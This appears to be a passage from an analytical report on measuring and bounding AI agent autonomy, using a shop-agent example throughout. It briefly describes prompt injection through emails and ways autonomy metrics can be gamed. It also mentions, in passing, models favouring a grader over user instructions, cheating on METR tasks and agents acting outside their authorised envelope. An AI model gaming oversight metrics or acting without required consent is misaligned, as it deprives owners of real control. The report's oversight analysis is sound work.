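If the shop owner spends 10 minutes giving the agent instructions and it then does acceptable work for 50 minutes, the fan-out is 60/10 = 6. In principle the owner could run six such shops. A longer neglect time doesn't raise the fan-out if the instructions take proportionally longer to write. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that can work alone for a long time but only accepts instructions in formal logic. If an agent needed a week of instructions for each week of work, its fan-out would be only 2.

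In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, revised the formula to

$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT}.$$

$IT$ is interaction time, and $AT$ is activity time, which runs from the user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A car moves while its driver steers it, and the driver can hardly neglect it, so its activity time is about the same as its interaction time and its fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup, then runs for days or months, so its fan-out is very high. The old formula in effect assumes that the robot keeps working while it receives instructions. If the shop agent stops work for those 10 minutes, its activity time is 50 minutes and its fan-out drops from 6 to 5.

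Olsen and Wood made the change because their first method had failed. They had put simulated robots in random places with random goals and timed how long each one ran before it arrived or got stuck. These neglect times were consistently longer than the ones they saw when people controlled the robots. Users redirected robots that were heading for dead ends before they got stuck, and many set shorter goals because they didn't trust the robots to handle small problems. A robot can also be active without being neglected, as when its user anxiously watches it work.

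*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) argues that neglect time had conflated how long a robot can manage by itself with how long a person thinks it can. In its model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate gets further from the robot's ability. In a study testing the model, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, as the new model predicted.

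The separation helps with part of the first test, because a change in the owner's trust no longer looks like a change in the agent. But skill still has a large effect on both numbers. A robot that can find its way around a tree needs less attention than one that stops in front of it, and the same robot can operate alone for longer where there are fewer trees.

Fan-out also depends on the user's software. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool that helps programmers plan and monitor several coding agents at once. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used the tool ran more agents simultaneously, completed more tasks and spent less effort keeping track of them. The better interface raised their fan-out even though the agents were no more independent. Some participants also felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking for them, so a person can supervise more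 agents while understanding less of what they do.

Neglect time is easy to compute, since it needs little more than a stopwatch and a definition of acceptable work, but it is also one of the easiest measures to game. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. A shop agent that waits an hour between emails could go unattended all day without making any more decisions for itself. A developer who wanted a low autonomy rating could have the agent request instructions it didn't need.

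### Counting human interventions

A more direct approach counts how often an agent needs a person. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) developed two such measures for agents that might encounter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Their agents label data as trusted or untrusted and check each proposed action against a security policy. Actions that pass go ahead, and the rest require human approval, called a human-in-the-loop (HITL) intervention. For example, if the shop agent tries to pay a bill because of an email from an unknown sender, the payment fails the check and the owner must approve it.

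Suppose an agent attempts $n$ tasks. Let $C$ be the set of tasks it completes, and let $v_i$ be the number of actions on task $i$ that fail the check. HITL load is the total number of interventions on completed tasks:

$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i \in C} v_i.$$

The task completion rate at $k$, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than $k$ interventions each:

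$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{i \in C : v_i \le k\}|}{n}.$$

Imagine that the shop agent attempts five tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite product descriptions | Yes | 0 |
| Answer questions about delivery | Yes | 0 |
| Reorder stock | Yes | 2 |
| Switch to a new supplier | Yes | 5 |
| Claim compensation from a courier | No | 9 |

The HITL load is 0 + 0 + 2 + 5 = 7, because the nine interventions on the failed task don't count. The agent completed two of the five tasks without any help, so TCR@0 is 40 per cent. Allowing two interventions per task adds the stock order and raises the rate to 60 per cent. Allowing five adds the new supplier, so TCR@5 is 80 per cent. Allowing more doesn't raise the rate, because the agent never completed the fifth task.

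TCR@k shows an owner how much more an agent would get done if it were allowed a few more interruptions. It also allows a fairer comparison between secure and undefended agents. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared secure agents that could not ask for help (TCR@0) with undefended agents whose every action went ahead as if a person had approved it (TCR@∞). The secure agents looked worse partly because only the undefended agents had this unlimited approval.

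Of the four kinds of number, this one comes closest to measuring autonomy in the sense of who is involved in decisions, but it still depends on skill. If a better model completed the courier claim without help, TCR@0 would rise from 40 to 60 per cent under the same rules. Dividing TCR@0 by TCR@∞ removes some of this effect, because it gives the share of completed tasks that needed no help. That share would rise only from 50 to 60 per cent.

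The load excludes failed tasks because Kolluri and colleagues expect that a person would have noticed and stopped the agent in most of them. In those runs, they saw the agent repeatedly attempt actions that broke the policy and made no progress. But excluding failed tasks lets an agent reduce its load by giving up. If the shop agent abandoned the new supplier after four interventions, its load would fall from 7 to 2. TCR@5 would also fall, from 80 to 60 per cent, so anyone who reports the load should report the completion rate too.

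The count also depends on what one intervention covers. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. The agent can ask the user to approve each action, which makes ten interventions. Or it can ask the user to endorse the email as trustworthy and then carry out all ten actions, which makes one. The agent takes the same actions in both cases. Asking once may be better for a busy user if the email is honest, but a developer could also use this method to make an agent appear to need less supervision.

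Someone also has to decide which actions need checking. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' tests, clicking and typing on a website counted as consequential, while scrolling and opening a new tab did not. An owner who removed every check would reduce the load to 0, and a developer who wanted to show close supervision could raise it by adding checks on trivial actions.

Kolluri and colleagues made these counts from records of what the agents did, without involving real people. They counted the actions that failed the policy check and assumed that a human would approve them. HITL load therefore measures how often an agent would have to ask for approval. It leaves out cases where the owner refuses a payment, corrects a mistake or calls off a sale halfway through.

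A raw count is hard to compare between short and long jobs. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents for chemistry research, divides the number of mandatory human approvals by the number of consequential decisions:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}.$$

An agent that needs approval for seven of its 70 decisions has an approval rate of 0.1. If it needs approval for all seven of seven decisions, the rate is 1, and the agent decides nothing important alone. But splitting one decision into several that need no approval lowers the rate, so the measure needs a fixed definition of what counts as a decision.

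*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, combines how often an agent takes the initiative and how much control it has over decisions into a single score. It cautions against reading the score as a measure of intelligence or performance. It also recommends tracking autonomy while the agent runs, since new tasks and the variability of language models can move it outside its intended range. One drawback of a single score is that an agent that starts many jobs but decides little might score the same as one that starts few and decides everything.

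### Inspecting the code

All of these measures require running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the program that connects the language model to its tools. This is cheaper and avoids the risk that the agent does harm during the test. They score the program on impact, meaning what the agent can do and where, and on oversight, meaning how far people can direct and monitor the agent.

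They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a widely used free software framework for building agents. Three researchers scored ten applications that used it. The numbers in brackets show how many applications they placed at each level:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only (0) | Specific tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
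| Environment (impact) | Limited internet access, memory and computing power (1) | Sealed off from the host machine (2) | Access to the internet and the host machine (7) |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed order of steps (2) | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges (5) | No limit (3) |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
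| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Many of these judgements depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can set `human_input_mode` to "always", "terminate" or "never". Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, but Composio consistently overrode a default that runs the agent's code in a sealed container. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the makers of such frameworks could therefore encourage responsible behaviour through the defaults they choose.

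The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa was only 0.47 for observability, and it was lowest, at 0.30, for actions, the attribute that most affects how much damage an agent could cause. It is hard to tell from AutoGen's settings what an agent can do, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework.

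Switching to a better language model doesn't change the result, so this method passes the test about skill more clearly than the others do. But two of its five attributes concern impact, which Feng and colleagues would leave out of autonomy. Cihon and colleagues don't add the attributes together, and a total would hide important differences. If lower, middle and higher levels earned one, two and three points, the applications Letta and GPT-Academic would get 13 and 12 points out of 15, even though Letta never consults its user and GPT-Academic always does.

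The code can also give a false impression of how much a person is involved. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but it may continue without an answer after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. In other applications, only one agent talks to the user, and it directs several others. Inspectors would find a human in the loop, even though that person doesn't see most of the work. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after it has tried several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They think the answer might depend on what kind of action comes next, which a general setting doesn't show.

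### What each number leaves out

Suppose the shop agent needs the owner's approval for every payment, and one thing about the arrangement changes. The four kinds of number respond differently:

| Change | Information measure | Fan-out | HITL load and TCR@k | Code inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better model works under the same rules | May rise or fall | Usually rises | TCR@k usually rises | No change |
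| The agent works at half the speed | No change per step | Rises | No change | No change |
| One approval covers ten payments | Depends on how the states are defined | Rises if the owner saves time | Load falls; TCR@k may rise | No change if the settings stay the same |
| The owner approves payments without reading them | No change | Rises | No change | No change |

When the owner stops reading, they hand the decisions to the agent, so its autonomy rises in practice. Only fan-out rises with it, because fan-out depends on how much time the owner spends. But fan-out also rises when the agent merely slows down, so an outsider who saw the increase could not tell which had happened.

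The information measure doesn't account for the principal, and fan-out omits the decisions an agent makes while unattended. HITL load counts a £5 payment and a £5,000 payment as one intervention each. Code inspection would show that the agent has access to the bank account, but not what it does there. An agent with an open-ended goal may do something its developer never considered.

Intervention counts are probably the best starting point for an owner who wants to limit an agent's autonomy, because they show how often the agent must involve a person and software can collect them automatically. The owner could use the same records to cap the number of actions between interventions. But the counts mean little unless someone other than the developer decides which actions are consequential and how much a single approval can cover.

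## How does task complexity change the autonomy an agent needs and gets?

An intervention count does not measure how hard the work was. If one agent sends a stock report and another runs a whole sales campaign, both without help, TCR@0 counts one completed task for each.

Robot engineers ran into this problem two decades ago. In 2003 the US standards agency NIST set up a working group to find a common way of rating unmanned vehicles. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out the result, which scores a system from 0 to 10 on three axes:

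| Axis | What raises the score | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | More subtasks and decisions, more collaboration, more planning during the job | A sale involves stock, suppliers and advertising at once |
| Environmental complexity | Fewer workable choices, faster and less predictable change | Competitors change their prices every day |
| Human independence | People spend less time planning the job and intervening in it | The owner sets a target and checks once a week |

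A score of about 4 for human independence means a person approves decisions and is involved 36 to 65 per cent of the time. At about 7 the person only sets strategic goals, and at 10 human involvement is close to zero. Huang and colleagues use "autonomy level" for this axis alone but treat the other two as its context, so they don't consider a washing machine highly autonomous just because it needs nobody during a wash.

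One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would meet its objectives. A robot in a flat, empty field can go anywhere, so the ratio is 1. If the shop agent can choose among ten suppliers and only two are reliable, the ratio is 5. If no choice works, the ratio is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard a correct choice is to carry out, so a railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1.

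### Why one score cannot replace three

Huang and colleagues considered averaging the mission, environment and independence axes into a single index but thought it would probably be too simple. They give three profiles, with scores in that order, that each add up to 15: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6).

Suppose the shop's sales campaign requires 5 on every axis. The first system meets the requirement. The second falls three points short on mission complexity, so it can manage only simple jobs, and its high independence makes this worse because nobody is watching when the work becomes too hard for it. The third could plan the campaign but would struggle in a market where prices change daily. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk rises with the gap, on any axis, between what a mission requires and what a system can handle, so an average of 5 can hide the risk.

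In the 2007 version, several scales were still undefined, and the working group had not decided whether a person's help makes a mission less complex. But the three axes make it possible to ask how independence changes as complexity rises.

### Small errors over many steps

A complex task usually takes more steps, and each step that a person reviews is another chance to miss something. Let $q$ be the probability that a step is harmful and the reviewer lets it through. If 1 per cent of the agent's steps are harmful and the reviewer misses a tenth of those, then $q = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, or 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one slip in $n$ steps is

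$$P(\text{at least one slip}) = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a reviewer slips on 1 in 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one slip is about 1 per cent over 10 steps and 9.5 per cent over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps it is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$, or 63 per cent, even though the reviewer is equally careful throughout. To keep the chance below 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, the owner would need a slip rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

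The calculation assumes that $q$ stays the same and that slips are independent, so one slip makes the next neither more nor less likely. Real errors probably cluster. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose the 1,000 steps come in 100 blocks of ten, and each block has a 0.1 per cent chance that all ten steps go wrong; otherwise none do. The average slip rate per step is still 0.1 per cent and the expected number of slips is still one. But the chance of at least one slip falls to 9.5 per cent, and slips now occur ten at a time. For a shop that could survive one bad payment but not ten, clustering may be worse.

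A task's difficulty depends on more than the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and recorded 23,392 attempts. Scores included partial credit for completed subtasks. The average fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A long file-conversion job may be easier to delegate than a short job with many interacting parts.

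Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent starts repeating itself or inventing the results of its tools. Their detector flags a sudden rise in the entropy of the agent's recent tool calls, meaning that the agent has begun switching between tools without an apparent plan. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19 per cent, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious strategies. A better model therefore doesn't necessarily need less supervision on long tasks.

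### What people do when tasks get harder

Complex tasks may get less supervision than simple ones, even though they seem to need more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines millions of interactions from two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, where the company can follow whole sessions. The second is its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. In the API data, Anthropic can see only single tool calls, such as sending a message or running a program, and cannot link them into sessions.

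To measure autonomy on the API, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls on a scale from 1, where the agent appeared to follow explicit human instructions, to 10, where it appeared to operate independently. Claude also rated risk on a similar scale. The scores had no fixed criteria, so they are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy, almost the same as cryptocurrency trading at 7.7, although trading is presumably much harder. The reminder agent scores highly because it doesn't need human help.

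Claude also judged each task's complexity and whether a person was involved. It found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If the number of steps is the reason, even a cautious shop owner will stop reviewing everything once the agent takes on a six-month campaign, but if experience is the reason, the owner might keep reviewing for as long as the agent is new to them. Anthropic can't separate the two with its API data because it doesn't know how long each user has been using agents through the API.

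Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in.

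That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting that changes this. And as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more corrections even if nobody watched more closely. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

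In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. In 35 per cent of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a consultant in the first case and an approver in the second. Complex work may therefore involve fewer people checking each step but more questions from the agent. These stops protect the owner only if the agent recognises when to stop, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not.

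### Longer turns and their limits

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have contributed to the fall, and people may also have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

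In a smaller example, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, people who build a tool are unusually well placed to know when they don't need to intervene.

These findings are limited because the data come from a single provider and Claude generated the labels. Anthropic could check the labelling on internal data but could not read customers' records for privacy reasons. The check found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87 and 67 per cent figures are probably too high. However, a customer's staff might review the agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view, which would make the figures too low. The gap between the two figures is more convincing than either figure alone, unless labelling errors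 were more common at one level of complexity.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API's tool calls and for most work in Claude Code. Programmers can test code before releasing it, but the shop owner can't test an email to a supplier in the same way. The API sample includes some safety tests that Anthropic could not distinguish from real work.

Anthropic followed this study with a report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The report builds on the earlier measures of autonomy, but its main question is whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

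### Task difficulty in human hours

Comparing complexity across tasks requires a common unit. METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need to complete them, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports models' time horizons at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task, times people on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. If $t$ is the human time, $h$ the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the prediction has the form

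$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. A shop owner would want a higher chance, but the horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability would have a 3-hour horizon at 80 per cent and a 38-minute horizon at 95 per cent.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of roughly twelve hours in early 2026, up from about five for Opus 4.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because too few of the test tasks were hard enough. In January METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or longer, but these were still only 31 of the 228 tasks. The estimate for the later GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or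 more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The shop agent needs judgement too, because no automatic test can show whether a price rise will annoy loyal customers.

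The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling rate of time horizons is robust, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

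Even a perfectly measured horizon would not measure autonomy, because the formula doesn't include what a principal allows. If the shop owner starts approving every payment, the agent has less autonomy but the same horizon. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences. Comparing Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon with Claude Code's 42-minute turns is misleading, since the first is how long a person would take and the second is how long the agent ran. Anthropic still thinks, based on both figures and its own staff's experience, that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle.

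That conclusion may not hold for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters inferred from models' other benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the messiness of real work shortens horizons that much, some of the supervision that looks excessive may be necessary.

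### How long can an agent run without review?

A horizon doesn't tell the owner when to check on the agent. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a formula for that interval. It treats the agent's work as a process whose average quality, the share of outputs that are correct, slowly declines until a person has to step in. The expected time until then is

$$T = \frac{C - p_{\min} - \lambda H}{\mu}.$$

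$C$ is the best quality the whole arrangement, including its reviewers, can achieve, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest quality the owner will accept. $H$ is the complexity of the workflow in bits, and $\lambda$ is the quality lost per bit. The numerator is therefore a safety margin. $\mu$ is the rate at which quality declines, for example because the market changes and the agent's knowledge goes out of date.

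Complexity here means how unpredictable the agent's path through the work is. A fixed sequence of steps adds nothing to $H$, while a free choice among eight equally likely routes adds $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Azevedo's example is a software-delivery workflow in which $C = 0.86$, $p_{\min} = 0.75$, $H = 2.3$ bits and $\lambda = 0.02$:

$$T = \frac{0.86 - 0.75 - 0.046}{0.012} \approx 5.3 \text{ time units}.$$

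If the drift rate is per week, the review interval is 5.3 weeks. Adding one eight-way choice would lower quality by another 0.06, leaving a margin of 0.004 and a review interval of about a third of a week. In this model, a modest increase in complexity can eliminate nearly all the time an agent can safely run without review.

According to the formula, the owner can also lengthen the interval by using a better agent or better reviewers, accepting lower quality, giving the agent fewer choices, directing reviewers to the least certain work (which reduces $\lambda$) or keeping conditions stable. If the margin is negative, no review schedule will achieve the required quality, and the owner has to change the system or divide the task. Even a positive margin may require a lot of reviewing. For example, a reviewer who catches 65 per cent of errors must check at least 85 per cent of an agent's outputs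 to raise its success rate from 55 to 80 per cent.

Azevedo warns against judging an agent by its work after reviewers have corrected it. At one stage of the example, outputs were right 62 per cent of the time before review and 90 per cent afterwards. An owner who saw only the 90 per cent figure might stop reviewing, and accuracy would drop back to 62 per cent. The same mistake could explain some of the auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users, although Anthropic's data can't show whether it does.

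The result depends on strong assumptions. Azevedo's model assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that reviewers catch a constant share of errors, and that different parts of the workflow fail independently. It also assumes that drift is steady and that complexity reduces quality by a fixed amount per bit, which Azevedo presents as an approximation that holds near one way of working. The agents don't adapt to the reviewer, unlike the models that learned to favour a grader over a user's instructions. In simulations built on the same assumptions, doubling the drift roughly halved the interval, as predicted, but the formula overestimated the interval by about 20 per cent. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two workflows than for setting exact dates.

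The model also tracks average quality, which can stay high even when a rare error does serious damage. An agent whose steps are right 99.9 per cent of the time is far above a 75 per cent threshold, so it could continue under the formula. But if each error is a harmful payment and errors are independent, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one harmful payment in 1,000 steps.

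## How would an agent limited by human consent work?

An owner who cannot afford even one harmful payment will want to stop it beforehand rather than review it a week later. The simplest consent-based constraint is an "approve" button that the owner must press before the shop agent can send a payment. How much this protects the owner depends on what they know when they press the button and what would happen if they refused.

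### What makes consent more than a click

Consent permits someone to do what would otherwise be wrong, such as taking another person's bicycle. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) draws on law and philosophy to list conditions for valid consent. The person consenting must express it without coercion, while mentally fit and paying attention. Their relevant beliefs must be true and complete. They must meet any legal requirement, such as a minimum age, and the party seeking consent must not mislead them or hold power over them.

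Understanding is probably the hardest condition for the shop owner to meet. Suppose the agent asks to pay £5,000 to a supplier. The owner needs to know that the supplier is new, that it wants the money in advance and what the agent plans to do with the goods. Websites and software companies often ignore this condition. They disclose their terms and treat a click as agreement, although users can rarely work out what will happen to their data. Singh points out that people accept such terms because the terms are complex and not open to negotiation. The owner could similarly click an approve button under a long plan without understanding it.

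The owner must also be free to refuse. Even without threats, the agent can make refusal difficult by asking late. If it asks for the £5,000 the day before the shop runs out of kettles, when no other supplier can deliver in time, an owner who refuses will have no kettles to sell. If it asked two weeks earlier, the owner would have time to look for another supplier.

Singh's list doesn't include withdrawal of consent, but a six-month plan needs it because the owner may change their mind after work has begun. A useful standard is Yudkowsky's "abortable" plan, which the agent can turn into a low-impact plan fairly quickly at any time. Switching off the agent isn't always enough. In Yudkowsky's example, an abort button must stop the tiny machines that an AI is building as well as the AI itself. If the shop owner calls off a sale, the agent must cancel the emails it has scheduled and the advertising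 it has booked. It cannot easily recall stock that has already left the warehouse, so it should ask for consent to the stock order separately.

An owner can also click "approve" without consenting. If they do so by accident, the payment goes ahead against their wishes, even though the agent had good reason to think it had permission. Singh distinguishes real consent from the acting party's belief that it had consent. A log of clicks is evidence of the agent's permission, but it can't show that the owner meant to give it.

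### What a person can approve

The owner can approve things of very different sizes:

| What the owner approves | What the agent may do next | What can change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| A single action, such as paying one invoice | Pay it once, then ask again | Little, unless the agent delays and the invoice is cancelled |
| A whole plan, such as a spring sale | Carry out every step in the plan | Stock and competitors' prices, so that some steps no longer make sense |
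| A source, such as a supplier's web page | Act on what the source contains | The contents, if the supplier edits the page |
| A range of actions, such as refunds up to £50 | Take any action in the range, as often as the need arises | The agent's tools, and the total cost of many small actions |

Approving single actions gives the owner the most control. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that a system should decide whether to authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start. Software can check most calls against a rule, so a person doesn't have to approve each one. They also want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards. Few of the documented deployments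 they found do all of this reliably.

A whole plan shows the owner how the steps fit together. Cancelling one advertisement looks harmless, but a plan to raise profit by cancelling every advertisement and ignoring refund requests does not. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* adds that the user must be able to confirm that a plan is acceptable by asking further questions. This is difficult for an open-ended plan, because the owner can approve the first month of the sale in detail but may have nothing definite to approve for later months.

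Approving a source saves even more time. In work by Kolluri and colleagues, a user endorsed an email and the agent carried out all ten items on the email's to-do list. But whoever controls the source then gains some of the owner's authority. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection similarly, as untrusted content that borrows the user's authority. The owner can reduce the danger by approving one version of a document, rather than whatever appears at its address, and by limiting what the agent may do in response to it.

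### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call a range of pre-authorised actions a delegation envelope. Organisations already work this way when they approve a rule once and let employees apply it. If $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent, the envelope is

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)\}.$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so an action must pass all four tests. It must be what the person asked for ($\sigma$), rest on acceptable evidence ($\epsilon$), follow a permitted method ($\pi$) and fall within the agent's authority ($\iota$). The agent acts without asking inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must escalate or do nothing outside the envelope.

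The main example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the extra fare is below a cap. It must use the current travel policy and flight availability data less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it can place a hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller. If the extra fare is close to the cap, it asks first, and it needs approval to change an international trip. If it asks for approval and doesn't get it, it releases the hold.

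An agent often can't be certain that an action passes all four tests. Armesto and Kolb therefore propose that the required confidence should rise with the severity of the action:

$$\Pr[\sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)] \ge \alpha(R(a)),$$

where $R(a)$ is the severity and $\alpha$ is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The shop agent might need 90 per cent confidence to refund £10 and 99.9 per cent to pay £5,000. This only works if the agent's confidence is accurate, and an overconfident agent would have a larger envelope than the owner intended.

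Actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. In the shop, each £25 refund for a faulty kettle is well below a £50 cap, but 60 of them cost £1,500. The envelope therefore needs rules about sequences and totals as well as single actions. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of separate actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

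If the set of possible actions stays the same, adding a condition to the rules can only shrink the envelope. Connecting the agent to a new tool may enlarge the envelope even though no rule has changed, so the owner should review the envelope first.

Armesto and Kolb haven't tested any of this, and both are executives at a company that develops such systems. The idea still has an advantage over a vague instruction, because the owner can read the boundary before the agent reaches it. The £50 cap is a measured limit, so an envelope combines consent with measurement.

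### Measuring when an agent should ask

Armesto and Kolb also propose measures of how well an agent chooses when to escalate. Suppose the shop agent considers 200 actions in a month, and 20 of them fall outside its envelope. It asks about 16 of those 20 and takes the other four without permission. It also asks about 24 actions it could have taken alone. The owner spends 30 seconds on each of the 40 requests and approves them all.

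| Measure | What it counts | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation precision | Share of requests where review changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was required | 16/40 = 40% |
| Escalation recall | Share of cases needing approval where the agent asked before acting | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-autonomy rate | Share of unauthorised actions the agent took without asking | 4/20 = 20% |
| Over-escalation rate | Share of all cases where the agent asked unnecessarily | 24/200 = 12% |
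| Burden on the reviewer | Human time per authorised action | 1,200 seconds/196 ≈ 6 seconds |

No single measure is enough. An agent that asked about every action would have perfect recall, but its precision would fall to 10 per cent and it would take 30 seconds of the owner's time per action. An agent that never asked would take none of the owner's time, but it would carry out all 20 unauthorised actions.

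The measures also fail to detect when the owner approves requests without reading them. If the owner starts approving each request in two seconds, the burden falls to 0.4 seconds per action, which looks like an improvement. Precision stays at 40 per cent, because a request counts as justified if the rules required it, even if the owner learned nothing from it. An evaluator would have to check separately whether the owner would notice a bad request, perhaps by including a few on purpose.

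### Asking a person or predicting the answer

A rule can require an agent to ask about payments over £50, but no list of rules covers every case in which the owner would object. In the remaining cases, how much the agent has to ask depends on how well it understands the user. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* starts with a system that has no understanding of human intentions. Its users might have to veto plans that cure a patient's cancer but kill the patient. A system that knows people care about health would propose fewer such plans. A more advanced system also models its users' beliefs and tells them when it expects a different outcome than they do. If the shop owner approves a cut in advertising and seems to think it won't affect next year's sales, this system would tell the owner that it expects sales to fall. This would help to meet Singh's condition that the person's beliefs be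 true.

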